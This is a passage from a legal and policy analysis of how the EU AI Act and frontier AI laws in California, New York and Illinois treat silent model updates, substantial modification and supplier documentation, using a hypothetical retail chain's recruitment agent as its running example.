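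A system's behaviour can also change when neither its code nor its model does. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to set ward alarms based on that score. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it, as planned. The second system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Small updates to a model could add up in a similar way. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require periodic checks on whether minor changes have added up to a substantial one, but warns about the cost.

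Article 25 further complicates silent changes to the model, because it makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. On a literal reading, a model company that pushed an update could become legally responsible for a recruitment agent it didn't know existed. The definition of substantial modification doesn't exclude this reading, though the Commission's forthcoming guidelines may well do so.

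The other concerns timing. Private companies' high-risk systems that are already in service on 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the chain had instead launched its agent in November 2027, it would have no high-risk duties until such a change. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether an update by the model provider counts as a change in the agent's design. If it does, an unannounced update could end the exemption without the chain knowing, and a chain that wanted to stay exempt would have a reason not to check for updates.

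### Frontier laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

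SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

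The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to judge whether an update qualifies. A company that saw an update as subtle, as OpenAI saw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, would probably not publish a new report. Even if it did, the required contents wouldn't help the retail chain much. SB 53 is about disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and an agent that shortlists fewer women falls far below that threshold.

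New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These auditors could ask for records that no customer can see, whereas California's reports contain only what developers write about themselves.

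These duties don't apply to someone who only writes orchestration code. The shop, the chain and OpenClaw's developers have trained no frontier model, so they have nothing to publish under these laws. The EU does almost the opposite with the recruitment agent and gives most of the duties to the company that chose the use. An auditor of an American agent could read the model provider's safety framework and still have no legal right to any document about the agent.

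### The dispute over documentation

All of these laws rely heavily on documents that companies write about their own products. This is defensible because a recruitment manager can do more with an honest error rate than with source code, and documentation can describe a closed model without revealing its weights. A false document also exposes the company to penalties that a vague blog post might not.

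Regulators can sometimes examine more than documents. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model directly, through its API or with access to source code. For AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, the Omnibus gave the office powers to inspect premises, appoint independent experts and order companies to keep data.

Those new powers mostly concern systems made by the same company as their model. The chain and its model provider are separate companies, so a national authority supervises the recruitment agent while the Commission supervises the model. The national authority can ask the AI Office to request the model's documentation. A consumer group or hired assessor can't make that request and has to rely on whatever the chain is willing and able to pass on.

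Critics of documentation can also point out that penalties for false statements work only if someone discovers the falsehood. If the model provider writes that its model hasn't materially changed since January, others in the chain can test that claim only from outside, with methods that miss small or rare changes. The assessor then depends on the word of a company that has an interest in the matter.

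As a compromise, Schnurr proposes letting suppliers give sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to each customer. The companies could arrange the third party by contract, but Article 25(4) provides no independent legal basis for either option. Apple and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which this work appeared. Their interests are a reason to examine the proposal's narrower reading of suppliers' duties carefully, though they don't refute the proposal.

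*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* uses control, foreseeability, benefit and capability to analyze how duties should be allocated. Under the control criterion, the model provider should give notice of silent changes, because it is the only company that can know about every change when it happens. The notice needn't reveal a trade secret, since a date, a version number and a sentence on what customers should retest would be enough. Critics are right that documentation can't prove which model is running, but a notice would tell companies further down the chain when to check, and current law doesn't clearly require one.

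The chain can ask for such notices in its Article 25(4) agreement. If the model provider refuses, the chain has to treat undisclosed changes as a known risk in its assessment and pay to test for them.
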